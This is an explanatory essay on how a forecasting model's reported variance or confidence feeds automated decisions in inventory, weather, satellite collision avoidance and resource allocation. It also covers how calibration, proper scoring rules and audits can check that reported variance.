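# How a Model's Reported Uncertainty Steers Automated Decisions, and How It Can Be Checked

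## What a model reports about its own uncertainty, and what acts on it

A model's forecast of an uncertain quantity, such as next week's demand for a product, has a central value, which is the model's single best estimate, and a width, which indicates how far from that estimate the outcome may plausibly fall. Many automated systems use both. Software that orders stock, schedules power stations or sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer may act differently when the width changes, even if the central value stays the same.

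Suppose a forecasting model predicts that two depots supplying the same product will each face demand of 100 units next week, with a standard deviation of 10 units at depot A and 30 at depot B. The company's software gives each depot enough stock to have a 90 percent chance of meeting demand. If demand is normally distributed, that means about 113 units at A and 138 at B, so B gets 25 more units even though the forecast demand is the same. When stock is short, B's larger standard deviation can also reduce A's share. In *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce*, Ye, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated competition for limited stock among 200 made-up products. An optimiser used each product's forecast to choose its stock level, subject to a cap on the total. The researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese company that runs online grocery platforms, and also tested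 their forecasting method on its sales data.

### The basic terms

The *forecast distribution* is the range of possible demands, with a probability for each. Its mean, here 100, is the *point estimate*. The variance, which is 100 for depot A and 900 for depot B, is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. People report a distribution's width as a variance, a standard deviation or an interval, and *reported variance* will mean any of these. A *quantile* is the value that the outcome has a stated probability of staying below. Depot B's 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile, is 138 units. Retailers often set stock levels at a quantile. *Case study*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends a high quantile for products that a shop almost never wants to run out of, and a lower one for products with easy substitutes, such as pencils.

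A model that answers a question instead of forecasting an amount reports a *confidence score*, the probability it assigns to its answer being right. For the question "will depot B sell out this week?" the output might be "no", with a score of 0.87. The score can be high even when the answer is wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows an image classifier that wrongly labelled one picture "typewriter keyboard" with a score of 83 percent and another "stone wall" with a score of 88 percent.

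A width often comes from an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts of the same event made with small differences between runs. Twenty versions of the demand model, each trained from a different random start, would give twenty figures for depot B, and their spread would show how much the forecast depends on the random start. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) reports that ensembles had become weather services' preferred tool for probability forecasts. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of methods for neural networks, still treats ensembles of separately trained networks as the gold standard.

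It takes many weeks of sales to tell whether 30 was the right width for depot B. If the forecasts have good *calibration*, demand stays below the 0.9 quantile in about nine weeks out of ten. A second property, *sharpness*, is how narrow the forecast distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend the sharpest forecasts that calibration allows.

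Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose early orders reveal each week whether demand at depot B will be high or low. A forecaster who ignores them and issues the same long-run distribution every week will still get the frequencies right, but will leave B overstocked in quiet weeks and short in busy ones. Gneiting and colleagues compared such a forecaster with one who used all the information in a simulation of 10,000 trials. Both passed the standard calibration check, although the uninformed forecaster's forecasts had twice the variance. In real retail data from one of Meituan's two platforms, Ye and colleagues similarly found that the best-calibrated method was also the least sharp. Its intervals were 41 percent wider than those of their own method, which had almost the same calibration error.

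A *proper scoring rule* rewards both properties. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines it as a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. For a 0.9 quantile, one such rule gives a penalty of 0.9 points for every unit by which demand exceeds the quoted level and 0.1 points for every unit by which it falls short. The average penalty is lowest at the level that demand stays below nine times in ten. By contrast, a forecaster rewarded only for how often demand stays below the quoted level should quote an enormous number, and one rewarded only for narrow intervals should report no uncertainty.

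### Chance, ignorance and their sum

Depot B's range could be wide for two reasons. B may serve a few builders who place large orders at irregular times, so that even years of records would leave next week hard to predict. Or B may have opened last month, so that the model has too few weeks of sales to estimate an ordinary week. Researchers call uncertainty from chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty from ignorance *epistemic*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

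Each member of an ensemble predicts its own mean and variance. The total variance is the average of the members' variances (chance) plus the variance of their means (ignorance). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) applies the same law to classifiers. Suppose that each member's prediction for depot B has a standard deviation of 18 units, and that the members' means have a standard deviation of 24. The total variance is 324 + 576 = 900, which gives the reported standard deviation of 30 units. If the two parts were swapped, the total would still be 900 and the software would ship the same 138 units.

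A rule that must pick a stock level today needs only the sum of the two uncertainties, because the cost of a shortage depends on how many customers come, not on why the forecast was wide. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this reasoning. The best action is the one with the lowest *expected loss*, which is the average loss over all outcomes weighted by their forecast probabilities, and that average depends only on the overall forecast distribution. The split between the two uncertainties matters when the rule has another option. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that some systems can refuse a case, delay it or collect more data first. At depot B, a few more weeks of sales data would narrow the forecast if its width came from ignorance, but would hardly narrow it if the width came from the builders.

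Researchers disagree about how firm the split is. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as chance or as ignorance depending on the model and its inputs. If the model had the builders' project schedules, much of the "chance" at depot B would disappear. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the textbook view that ignorance is whatever more data would remove, and distinguishes a part that more data of the same sort would not reduce. For example, if a depot sells out every week, its sales records will never show how much more its customers wanted. Checking the total width against outcomes avoids most of this dispute.

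### From the model to the order

The path from model to action has more steps than the depot example suggests, and the width can change at each of them. Models often produce only a few quantiles. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) describes predicting a set of quantiles and interpolating between them as "common industry practice". *Distribution-Free Multi-Horizon Forecasting and Vending System*, by Quenneville-Bélair, Wolff and colleagues at Amazon, describes a service that returns any quantile a user requests, using straight lines between the known quantiles and an exponential curve beyond the last one. A quantile far out in the tail therefore depends as much on the choice of curve as on the model.

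Next comes the *decision rule*, the fixed procedure that turns the forecast into an action without a person choosing each time. In inventory software it usually sets a safety stock, the reserve above expected demand (13 units at depot A and 38 at B). SAP's *Calculating the Safety Stock and the Reorder Level* lays out the sequence for an older release of the company's business software:

1. The system calculates the safety stock from the service level a planner has chosen, the replenishment time and the past accuracy of the forecast.
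2. It adds the demand forecast for the replenishment period, which gives the reorder level.
3. When remaining stock falls below that level, it marks the product for planning.
4. The next planning run generates a purchase requisition automatically.

One setting can determine whether the forecast's reported uncertainty affects stock at all. Oracle's replenishment software offers two main methods for calculating safety stock. The "service level" method uses the forecast's percentage error. The "days of cover" method multiplies average daily demand by a fixed number of days, so 30 units a day for three days gives a safety stock of 90. Under the second method, depots A and B would receive identical stock whatever variance the model reported.

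Several people take part in this process, but probably few of them see the variance itself. The analyst who builds the model can inspect it, while the planner who configures the software sees a service level and a menu of methods. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) studies a consumer-goods company that uses a formula to convert the standard deviation into a fixed number of days of cover, then works with that number. The buyer comes last. AWS's *Configuring Auto Replenishment* describes a system that releases approved purchase orders at set times, so someone may still have to approve them, but an order needs only a product, a quantity and a date, and the variance is already factored into the quantity.

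A model's confidence score often determines whether a person looks at a case at all. Under *abstention*, the system declines to decide when the score falls below a threshold and may pass the case to a reviewer. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a model 95 percent confident in a wrong answer may go unquestioned, while high reported uncertainty gives someone the chance to step in. An inflated score removes that chance because the reviewer never learns of the case.

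### Why a reported variance may be wrong

The simplest reason is an error. Consultant Michel Baudin's blog (2012) describes a safety-stock spreadsheet whose demand term multiplied the standard deviation of daily demand by the square of the average replenishment time. It should have multiplied the variance of daily demand by the average replenishment time. With a replenishment time of 20 days and a daily standard deviation of 5 units, the spreadsheet gives 2,000 where the right figure is 500. With a daily standard deviation of 50, it gives 20,000 where the right figure is 50,000. The error therefore leads to too much safety stock for steady products and too little for volatile ones. According to Baudin, the results made no sense, but they caused no shortage and nobody noticed. Larger firms have had faulty widths too. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* recounts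 that the company once produced point forecasts and used a separate "Distribution Engine" to estimate widths from past errors. The widths were poorly calibrated, and Amazon moved to models that forecast quantiles directly.

In cases of neglect, the arithmetic may be correct, but nobody has revisited an assumption or a placeholder. The consumer-goods company's formula multiplies the standard deviation of weekly errors by the square root of the replenishment time, which is correct only if errors in different weeks are uncorrelated. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues found strong positive correlation between successive errors in 50.3 percent of the 153 products they examined, with an average of 0.35 in that group. For a two-week replenishment time, a correlation of 0.35 makes the true standard deviation 16 percent larger than the formula's. Their replacement method cut average inventory by 9.9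 percent in a simulation, with no statistically significant loss in the share of units served, but it changes several things at once, so the saving is not due to a better variance estimate alone. Placeholders are cruder than such assumptions. StockIQ's *How is Standard Safety Stock calculated*, a vendor's manual, gives an error of 100 percent for a product with no forecast record yet, which is sensible for a new product if someone later replaces it.

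The third reason is that people who produce a forecast may have an interest in the result. A depot manager whose bonus depends on never running out gains from a wide forecast, while a bank may gain from a narrow one, since lower reported risk can mean less capital to hold. Gneiting's slides on forecast verification describe a company that hires a forecaster and expects the forecaster's real assessment, but will get it only if that assessment also earns the best expected score. A proper scoring rule meets that condition, but only while the score is all the forecaster cares about, and the depot manager also cares about the bonus. People can influence the result without falsifying any numbers. Anaplan, a planning-software company, lets users base safety stock on the variability of past demand, on average forecast error, or on forecast error after a correction for outliers. Each choice is defensible,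 but a manager under pressure to cut inventory has an obvious reason to prefer whichever gives the smallest figure.

The cause of a wrong width can't be identified from the width alone. If depot B's true standard deviation is 20 and the model reports 30, any of these explanations could fit. Comparing many forecasts helps somewhat, because an interest produces errors in one direction and a slip like Baudin's produces errors in both, though neglect can produce either pattern.

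### What counts as an audit

An *audit* here means a test of reported uncertainty against outcomes, and of its effect on decisions, by someone other than its producer. By this deliberately strict definition, Amazon's discovery of faults in its own Distribution Engine was useful but was not an audit. Ye and colleagues at Meituan compared their model's quantiles with recorded sales, then ran a seven-day randomised trial in which the model reduced overstocking by 8 percent at the same rate of stockouts. They tested both outcomes and decisions, but this was not an audit either, because they had built the model. Unaudited uncertainty estimates may therefore still be correct, and their producers may have tested them.

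An outsider can do the first half of an audit with only stored forecasts and reliable outcomes, without access to the model. This follows from a principle Gneiting and colleagues adopt, that forecasts should be judged only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, regardless of where the forecasts came from. The second half also requires the decision rule. Fields differ a good deal in how much of this auditing they do. Meteorologists routinely compare forecasts with outcomes, a practice they call *verification*, and they developed much of the method. Retailers have a harder time even when they want to audit, because sales records miss some of the demand once a product sells out. At Meituan, stockouts affected nearly a fifth of the records.

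Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none can replace the others. Theory can prove that a given rule will act differently when the variance changes, but not how often real systems use that rule. Operational records show whether the widths matched the outcomes in daily use, though usually not why they failed. Case histories are better for explaining failures, although Baudin's spreadsheet proves only that such an error can persist unnoticed, not how common it is. Experiments can isolate the effect of the reported variance by changing it while holding the point estimate fixed, often in a setting simpler than the real one. The texts of rules establish what an organisation must report or test, but checking whether it complies requires the operational records.

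## How a change in variance alone changes a decision

The same change in a reported variance can increase the amount of stock ordered under one decision rule, reduce it under another, and leave it unchanged under a third, because the rules turn forecasts into costs or scores differently. This is easiest to see with normal distributions, by holding every point estimate fixed, changing one distribution's width, and calculating the result.

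### Acting when a probability crosses a threshold

A fruit grower can run heaters overnight for £100, or leave them off and risk losing £1,000 of blossom to frost. The forecast minimum temperature is 2°C, and frost forms below 0°C. If the standard deviation is 1 degree, 0°C is two standard deviations below the forecast, and the probability of frost is 2.3 percent. The expected loss from leaving the heaters off is then £23, less than the cost of running them. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees, the probability is 15.9 percent and the expected loss is £159, so the grower should turn the heaters on.

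Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. If protection costs *C* and an unprotected event costs *L*, the user should act when the probability of the event exceeds *C/L*. For the grower, that threshold is 10 percent. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use the same ratio to explain the rule to customers of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learned weather ensemble, traces the rule to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

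Doubling the standard deviation leaves the decision unchanged on most nights. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, the grower should heat whenever the forecast mean is below 1.3°C, and with 2 degrees, whenever it is below 2.6°C. The decision changes only on nights when the forecast mean is between those two temperatures. The number of such nights in a season depends on the local climate, so the grower can't work out from the formula how much the reported standard deviation matters over a year.

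A wider forecast can also lower the probability of frost. If the mean is -1°C, that probability is 84 percent at a standard deviation of 1 degree and 69 percent at 2 degrees. Widening the forecast moves the probability towards 50 percent, whether it started above or below. The grower acts at 10 percent, so a wider forecast can lead him to turn the heaters on but never to leave them off. The opposite is true for a neighbour who acts at 75 percent because her heaters cost £750 to protect the same £1,000 of blossom. The width doesn't affect the decision of a grower whose threshold is exactly 50 percent.

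Software can respond to a forecast's variance even if it receives only a quantile. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that a user can apply the cost-loss rule to a quantile instead of a probability. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who needs protection from rain should act if the 90th percentile of forecast rainfall is above zero. For frost, the same person would use the 10th percentile of temperature, which is 0.7°C for the narrower forecast and -0.6°C for the wider one.

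An interval is harder to use than a probability. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a calibrated probability translates directly into a decision, while a set of possible answers, built to include the true one with a chosen frequency, gives no measure of how credible each answer is. If the grower knew only that the temperature would probably fall between -1°C and 5°C, they couldn't apply the cost-loss rule without assuming how the probability was distributed within that range.

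### When more uncertainty makes a collision look less likely

Frost includes every temperature below zero, but two satellites collide only if they pass within a few metres of each other. For an outcome with such a narrow range, widening the forecast first raises the probability and then lowers it.

Suppose that tracking data put two satellites 50 metres apart at their closest approach, and that they will collide if their centres come within 10 metres. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, give 1 in 10,000 as the typical collision probability at which an operator moves a satellite. The estimated distance of 50 metres then leads to three different results:

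| Standard deviation of the relative position, in each direction | Collision probability | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | about 1 in 78,000 | none |
| 35 metres | about 1 in 68 | manoeuvre |
| 1,000 metres | about 1 in 20,000 | none |

Aerospace researchers call the fall from the second row to the third *probability dilution*. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains it by measuring all distances in standard deviations. As the standard deviation grows, the collision zone shrinks and moves closer to the centre of the distribution, where probability is densest. At first, moving closer raises the collision probability more than the shrinking lowers it. Near the centre the density is almost flat, so moving closer adds little and the probability falls as the zone shrinks.

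Dilution also caps the calculated collision probability. When the standard deviation is ten times the satellites' combined size, the calculation gives at least a 99.5 percent chance of safety, even if the best estimate is a head-on collision. Balch and colleagues say that ratios above ten are typical, because satellites are metres across and the uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, give a formula for the chance that a real head-on collision would trigger a manoeuvre. With the 10-metre collision distance and the 1-in-10,000 threshold, that chance is about 50 percent at a standard deviation of 500 metres, and zero above 707 metres. They calculated average detection rates of 71 percent for Terra, 39 percent for the Fermi telescope and 70 percent for NOAA 20, using records from 2021 to 2024 and assuming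 that operators decide one day ahead.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) assumes that analysts can estimate the uncertainty accurately, and dilution still occurs. Comparing the reported uncertainty with later tracking data would therefore not reveal the problem.

Researchers disagree about whether the low probability is wrong. Balch and colleagues distinguish variation in a satellite's path from error in measuring it. If two satellites were certain to collide, firing a poorly controlled thruster on one would make a collision less likely, but recalculating their paths from worse data would not. Several commenters on an online essay, *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, saw no paradox. They argued that few pairs of satellites collide, so someone who knows almost nothing about a pair should think a collision unlikely, just as someone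 who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can expect not to win.

Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation of collision probability treats every possible miss, near or far and in any direction, as equally likely before the tracking data arrive. That may be a reasonable way to express ignorance, but nobody has shown that real encounters follow this pattern, so the result may not match the long-run frequency of collisions. This seems to me the stronger criticism, because operators compare the result with a fixed threshold as though it were a frequency.

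NASA's collision-avoidance team has decided to treat a diluted probability like any other. Hejduk and colleagues argue that an operator needs positive evidence of danger before moving a satellite, since thrusters can stick and a manoeuvre interrupts scientific work. They add that about 95 percent of the debris large enough to end a mission is too small to track, and that operators already accept the risk from it. They also compared three rules on about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA spacecraft. Two days before closest approach, the standard rule called for 48 manoeuvres. A rule that used the highest probability obtainable by reducing the uncertainty called for 95. A third rule, which required the satellites' uncertainty regions to stay apart as Balch and colleagues recommend, called for 364.

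Those counts measure how many extra manoeuvres the stricter rules would require, but not how many of them would have prevented a collision. A less burdensome response is to track the objects again. The satellite-tracking service Satcat explains in its documentation, *Pc Dilution*, that the standard figure may understate the risk in such cases. The service reports the highest probability beside that figure and suggests assigning more sensors.

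### Ordering stock when shortage and surplus cost different amounts

A company can derive a service level, such as the 90 percent at the two depots, from its costs. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs £9 and each unsold unit costs £1. Ordering one more unit saves £9 if demand exceeds the order and wastes £1 if it does not. The company should keep adding units until the expected saving equals the expected waste, which happens when the order has a 90 percent chance of covering demand.

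*Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues, 2012) gives the general result. If a missing unit costs *p* and a surplus unit costs *h*, the best order is the quantile of demand at probability *p*/(*p* + *h*). For normal demand with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that order is μ + *z*σ, where *z* is the same quantile of a standard normal distribution. When that probability is 90 percent, *z* is 1.28, so each extra unit of standard deviation adds 1.28 units to the order.

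When a surplus item costs more than a missing one, *z* is negative and a wider forecast reduces the order. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Determination of Expected Profit for Newsboy for Uniform Demand* describes the problem using a sales price, an item cost and a salvage price, the amount the seller gets for a leftover item. A florist who buys bouquets for £8, sells them for £10 and throws away the rest loses £2 of profit on each missing bouquet and £8 on each surplus one, so the best order covers demand only 20 percent of the time. If forecast demand is 100 bouquets, the best order is 92 at a standard deviation of 10 and 75 at a standard deviation of 30.

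The width also determines the company's expected loss. At the best order, the expected cost of shortage and surplus together is (*p* + *h*)φ(*z*)σ, where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*. Rossi derives the expected cost for normal demand in *The Newsvendor problem*. The formula is this simple because expected shortage and expected surplus are both proportional to σ once *z* is fixed. With the depots' costs, it gives about £1.75 for each unit of standard deviation, or £18 at A and £53 at B.

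Overstating or understating the standard deviation costs the company money. Suppose that depot B's true standard deviation is 20 units. If the model reports 20, the company orders 126 units and its expected cost is £35. If the model reports 30, the company orders 138 units and the expected cost rises to £41. If it reports 10, the company orders 113 units and the expected cost rises to £44. Understating the standard deviation by 10 is more expensive here than overstating it by 10. The company would also underestimate its expected cost, calculating only £18 instead of £44. Power-grid operators face a similar choice when they decide how much spare generating capacity to hold.

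### Sharing a fixed supply

When the total supply is fixed, one forecaster's reported variance can change how much someone else receives. Suppose a health agency has 232.9 units of a medicine for two regions, each with a forecast need of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. The agency wants to minimise the total expected unmet need. Moving a unit from region A to region B helps only if B would otherwise run short, and hurts only if A then runs short. The agency should therefore move units until both regions have the same probability of a shortage. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) derive this rule for any number of regions and note that inventory researchers often attribute it to Hadley and Whitin (1963).

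With equal forecasts, each region gets 116.45 units and has a 5 percent risk of shortage. If B's forecaster reports a standard deviation of 20 when the true figure is still 10, equalising the stated risks gives A 111.0 units and B 121.9. The stated risk is then 13.6 percent in both regions. That is A's real risk, but B's has fallen to 1.4 percent. Total expected unmet need rises from 0.42 units to 0.74, nearly all of it in A, even though A's forecast has not changed.

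For normal forecasts, the rule gives each region its mean and then divides the remainder in proportion to the standard deviations. If both forecasters doubled their standard deviations, the allocation would stay the same. An agency that looked only at allocations would therefore never notice if all the forecasters exaggerated their uncertainty by the same factor.

The effect reverses when the supply is smaller than the total forecast need. With 180 units, two regions with identical forecasts get 90 each. If B instead reports a standard deviation of 20, it gets 86.7 and A gets 93.3, because the rule divides the 20-unit shortfall in proportion to the standard deviations. A region trying to gain by exaggerating its uncertainty would need to know how much the agency had to share.

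Gerding and colleagues used real forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions for 3 January 2022 to simulate dividing 15,000 units of medical supplies among the US states, with one unit needed per admission. The JHUAPL-Bucky model scored better on a standard accuracy measure than the CU-select model, and in many states its forecasts were centred closer to the outcome. Yet its allocation left 1,358 units of need that a perfect allocation would have met, compared with 669 for CU-select. It sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. The two models' forecasts differed in their centres as well as their widths, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of variance. But it shows that when supply is fixed, a good allocation depends on forecasting regions correctly relative to one another, which accuracy in each region separately does not guarantee.

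### Penalties and bonuses for uncertainty

Some rules include the variance in an option's score. A cautious investor might rank projects by their expected profit minus *a* times half the variance, where *a* sets how cautious the investor is. Suppose that *a* is 1 and profits are in thousands of pounds. One project has an expected profit of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 9.5. Another has an expected profit of 9 and the same standard deviation, so it scores 8.5. If the first project's reported standard deviation rises to 2, its score falls to 8 and the second project ranks first. The order changes when the first project's variance passes 3.

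The theory of choice under risk justifies the formula. If the investor's satisfaction with a profit *x* is -exp(-*ax*), each extra pound matters less than the one before. If the profit is normally distributed, the investor's average satisfaction then equals the satisfaction from a guaranteed profit of the mean minus *a* times half the variance. Because the penalty is proportional to the variance, doubling the standard deviation quadruples the penalty. Modestly overstating a project's standard deviation can therefore increase its penalty a lot.

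Exploration rules add a bonus for uncertainty. A news site that wants to learn which articles readers like might show the article with the highest estimated click rate plus two standard deviations. If two articles have estimates of 5.0 and 4.8 percent, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, their scores are 5.4 and 5.2, and the site shows the first. If the second article's standard deviation is 0.5 instead, its score is 5.8, and the site shows that one. The rule includes the bonus because an uncertain article might be better than its estimate suggests, and showing it lets the site find out.

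The bonus should shrink as readers' clicks narrow the estimate. If a faulty model kept reporting an uncertainty of 0.5, the site would keep choosing the article even after thousands of readers had confirmed the 4.8 percent estimate. The same thing can happen if the reported uncertainty includes chance variation in clicks as well as ignorance of the click rate. To get an option chosen, a person would report a wide forecast to the news site but a narrow one to the investor.

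### Weighting estimates by their precision

A reported variance can also change a point estimate later in a system. Suppose two models forecast demand at the same depot, one at 100 units with a standard deviation of 10 and the other at 130 with a standard deviation of 20. A common way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The first model then gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast is 106. If the second model instead reports a standard deviation of 10, the weights are equal and the combined forecast is 115. Software that receives only the combined figure will treat this as a change in expected demand.

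*Shrinkage* applies the same weighting to a single estimate and an earlier expectation, called a prior. For example, a charity might be choosing between two tutoring programmes. Past programmes have changed test scores by an average of 0 points, with a standard deviation of 5. A small trial of the first programme finds an effect of 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, and a large trial of the second finds 6 points with a standard deviation of 1. The charity multiplies each result by the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and trial variances. This halves the first estimate to 5.0 points and reduces the second by 4 percent to 5.8.

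The second programme now ranks first, although its trial found the smaller effect. This correction is sensible if the reported standard deviations are right, because a small trial can produce a large effect by luck. But if the first programme's analysts had reported a standard deviation of 4, their estimate would have been 6.1 and their programme would have ranked first. Analysts therefore have an incentive to report a small standard deviation when their result is above the prior average, and a large one when it is below, since a large one moves their estimate up towards that average.

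### When the variance has no effect

A wholesaler who can sell any amount of grain at a fixed price per tonne should choose the field with the highest expected yield. Revenue is proportional to yield, so the variance doesn't affect average revenue. The variance can matter when there is a constraint. Suppose the wholesaler has one lorry, which holds 100 tonnes, and must leave any excess behind. A field with an expected yield of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10 will deliver 96 tonnes on average, compared with 93 from a field with an expected yield of 95 and the same standard deviation. If the first field's standard deviation is 30 instead, it will deliver only 88 tonnes on average, and the wholesaler should choose the second.

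If a system must state a single value and its loss is the square of its error, a change in variance alone does not change the best value to state. The expected loss is the variance plus the squared distance between the stated value and the mean, so the best value is always the mean, and the expected loss is then equal to the variance. The variance can still change the decision if the system has a way to avoid this loss, such as asking for a human review. If a review removes the error entirely but adds a fixed loss of 9, in units of squared error, the system should ask for one whenever the standard deviation exceeds 3. Abstention thresholds for AI models use a similar comparison.

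In all these cases, the rule compares two actions by calculating how much better the first would do than the second for each possible outcome, then averaging that difference over the forecast distribution. It chooses the first action if the average is positive, so changing the variance reverses the choice exactly when it changes the sign of the average.

If the advantage is a straight-line function of the outcome, its average depends only on the mean, so a change in variance alone cannot reverse the decision. A reversal requires a curve, kink or jump in the advantage, and an effect large enough to overcome the first action's lead. If the advantage is a smooth function *g* and the forecast is fairly narrow, the average is approximately *g*(μ) + ½*g*″(μ)σ², where *g*″ measures the curvature. The first term is the lead at the mean and the second is the effect of the variance. More variance favours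 the first action if *g* curves upwards everywhere, and the second if it curves downwards everywhere. The frost example has a jump at 0°C, so the direction of the effect depends on which side of freezing the mean is.

A small error in the variance can therefore change the decision when two options are nearly tied, while even a large error may not change it when one option is well ahead. A reviewer looking for the decisions most vulnerable to such errors should start with the cases where the options are closest to switching places.

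### Whether a good rule should respond to the variance

Systems should take the variance into account. The grower who ran the heaters on the less certain night made the better choice, given the forecast. A rule that used only the mean would have left the blossom unprotected on both nights.

Weather forecasts provide some evidence that this matters in practice. Palmer and Richardson compared decisions based on an ensemble with decisions based on a single high-resolution forecast, for daily rainfall above 5 millimetres in Europe in the summer of 2014. The ensemble was more valuable at every cost-loss ratio, both four and six days ahead. For users with very high or very low ratios, the single forecast was no better than knowing only how often such rain usually falls.

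Part of that advantage comes from having any probability to act on. Palmer and Richardson report that adding a distribution of typical past errors improved the single forecast, but that the ensemble was still better in the medium range. This suggests that a spread that changes with the weather is more useful than a fixed one, although the ensemble's central forecast may also have been more accurate.

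*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for AI weather models, with an exception. One day ahead, an ensemble had value for cost-loss ratios from 0.01 to 0.89, while single forecasts from another model, Aardvark, had value only from about 0.06 to 0.56. For unusually strong winds, the ranges were 0.04 to 0.25 for the ensemble and 0.08 to 0.28 for Aardvark, so a user with a ratio of 0.27 would have benefited from the single forecast but not from the ensemble.

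Changing a decision in response to the variance is justified only if the reported variance is accurate. Hullman and colleagues explain that calibrated probabilities let people with different costs weigh their true risk, so the grower and the neighbour can use the same forecast. If the true standard deviation is 1 degree and the model reports 2, the grower spends £100 on heating to avoid an expected loss of £23. If the true figure is 2 and the model reports 1, the grower saves £100 but takes on an expected loss of £159. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* notes that a user can correct for an unreliable forecast by adjusting the threshold, but that requires knowing how often the event follows each stated probability.

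Without such a correction, a simpler rule may do better. Gerding and colleagues compared nine COVID-19 forecasting models with a rule that used no forecasts and divided supplies among states in proportion to population. Over 13 weeks, only one model, an ensemble that combined forecasts from many teams, produced better allocations on average than the population rule.

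## What outcomes can and cannot reveal about a reported variance

Suppose the model for depot B forecasts 100 units with a standard deviation of 30, and customers then ask for 145. If 30 is right, demand misses the forecast by 45 or more in about 13 weeks out of 100. If the true figure is 20, this happens in about 2 weeks out of 100. Demand of exactly 145 is 2.7 times as likely under 30 as under 20, but that is weak evidence, and demand of exactly 100 would have favoured 20. Foster and Vohra (2011) begin *Calibration* with the same puzzle for probabilities, asking whether a forecast of a 25 percent chance of rain was wrong if it rains.

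An extreme outcome can discredit a forecast. Demand of 400 units would do so here, because it is ten standard deviations above the mean. But the error could be in the mean, the standard deviation or the assumption of a normal distribution.

A test of reported variances therefore has to pool many outcomes, and variances that are too high can offset ones that are too low. A common method divides each squared error by the reported variance and checks that the results average 1. If the true standard deviation is 10 at every depot, and the model reports 15 at half of them and 8 at the rest, the average is still almost exactly 1.

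### No score works for a variance alone

A company cannot avoid this problem by paying forecasters according to a score that is best, on average, when they report the true variance, because no such score exists. Statisticians call a quantity *elicitable* if some score has its best expected value only at the true figure. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that means and quantiles are elicitable. The variance is not, because it fails a condition the paper gives for every elicitable quantity: if the quantity has the same value for two distributions, it must also have that value for any mixture of the two.

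To prove this by contradiction, suppose a suitable score exists and lower scores are better. If the outcome is certain to be 0, its variance is 0, so a report of 0 must score better than a report of 1/4. The same is true if the outcome is certain to be 1. If a fair coin decides between the two outcomes, the variance is 1/4, so a report of 1/4 must have the best expected score. But a report of 0 scores better whichever way the coin falls, so it also scores better on average, which is a contradiction.

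*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that the same argument works for any two distributions with equal variances and different means. Allowing only normal forecasts doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier ensemble example, each member had a variance of 324 and the members' means had a variance of 576, for a total of 900. If a score favoured 324 over 900 for every normal forecast with a variance of 324, it would also favour 324 after averaging over normally distributed means. But that average is a normal distribution with a variance of 900, so the score would favour the wrong variance.

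The remedy is to ask for the mean as well. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) explain in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that the mean and variance are elicitable together because they carry the same information as the averages of the outcome and of its square. A company could ask for both averages, score each by its squared error, and subtract the square of the first from the second to get the variance. For the coin, both averages are 1/2, and 1/2 - 1/4 gives the correct variance of 1/4.

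Scoring the reported mean and variance together also prevents an error in one from hiding an error in the other. Suppose that true demand at depot A has a mean of 104.6 and a standard deviation of 10, but the model reports a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 11. The average squared error is then about 121, which nearly equals the reported variance even though both reported numbers are wrong.

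If the mean is known, an auditor can score a reported variance by comparing it with the squared distance of each outcome from that mean. For a normal variable with a mean of zero, Gneiting's results imply that the expected squared error is lowest when the forecaster reports the true variance, while the expected absolute error is lowest at 0.455 times the true variance. An auditor who chose absolute error because it is less sensitive to extreme values would therefore reward forecasters for reporting less than half the true variance.

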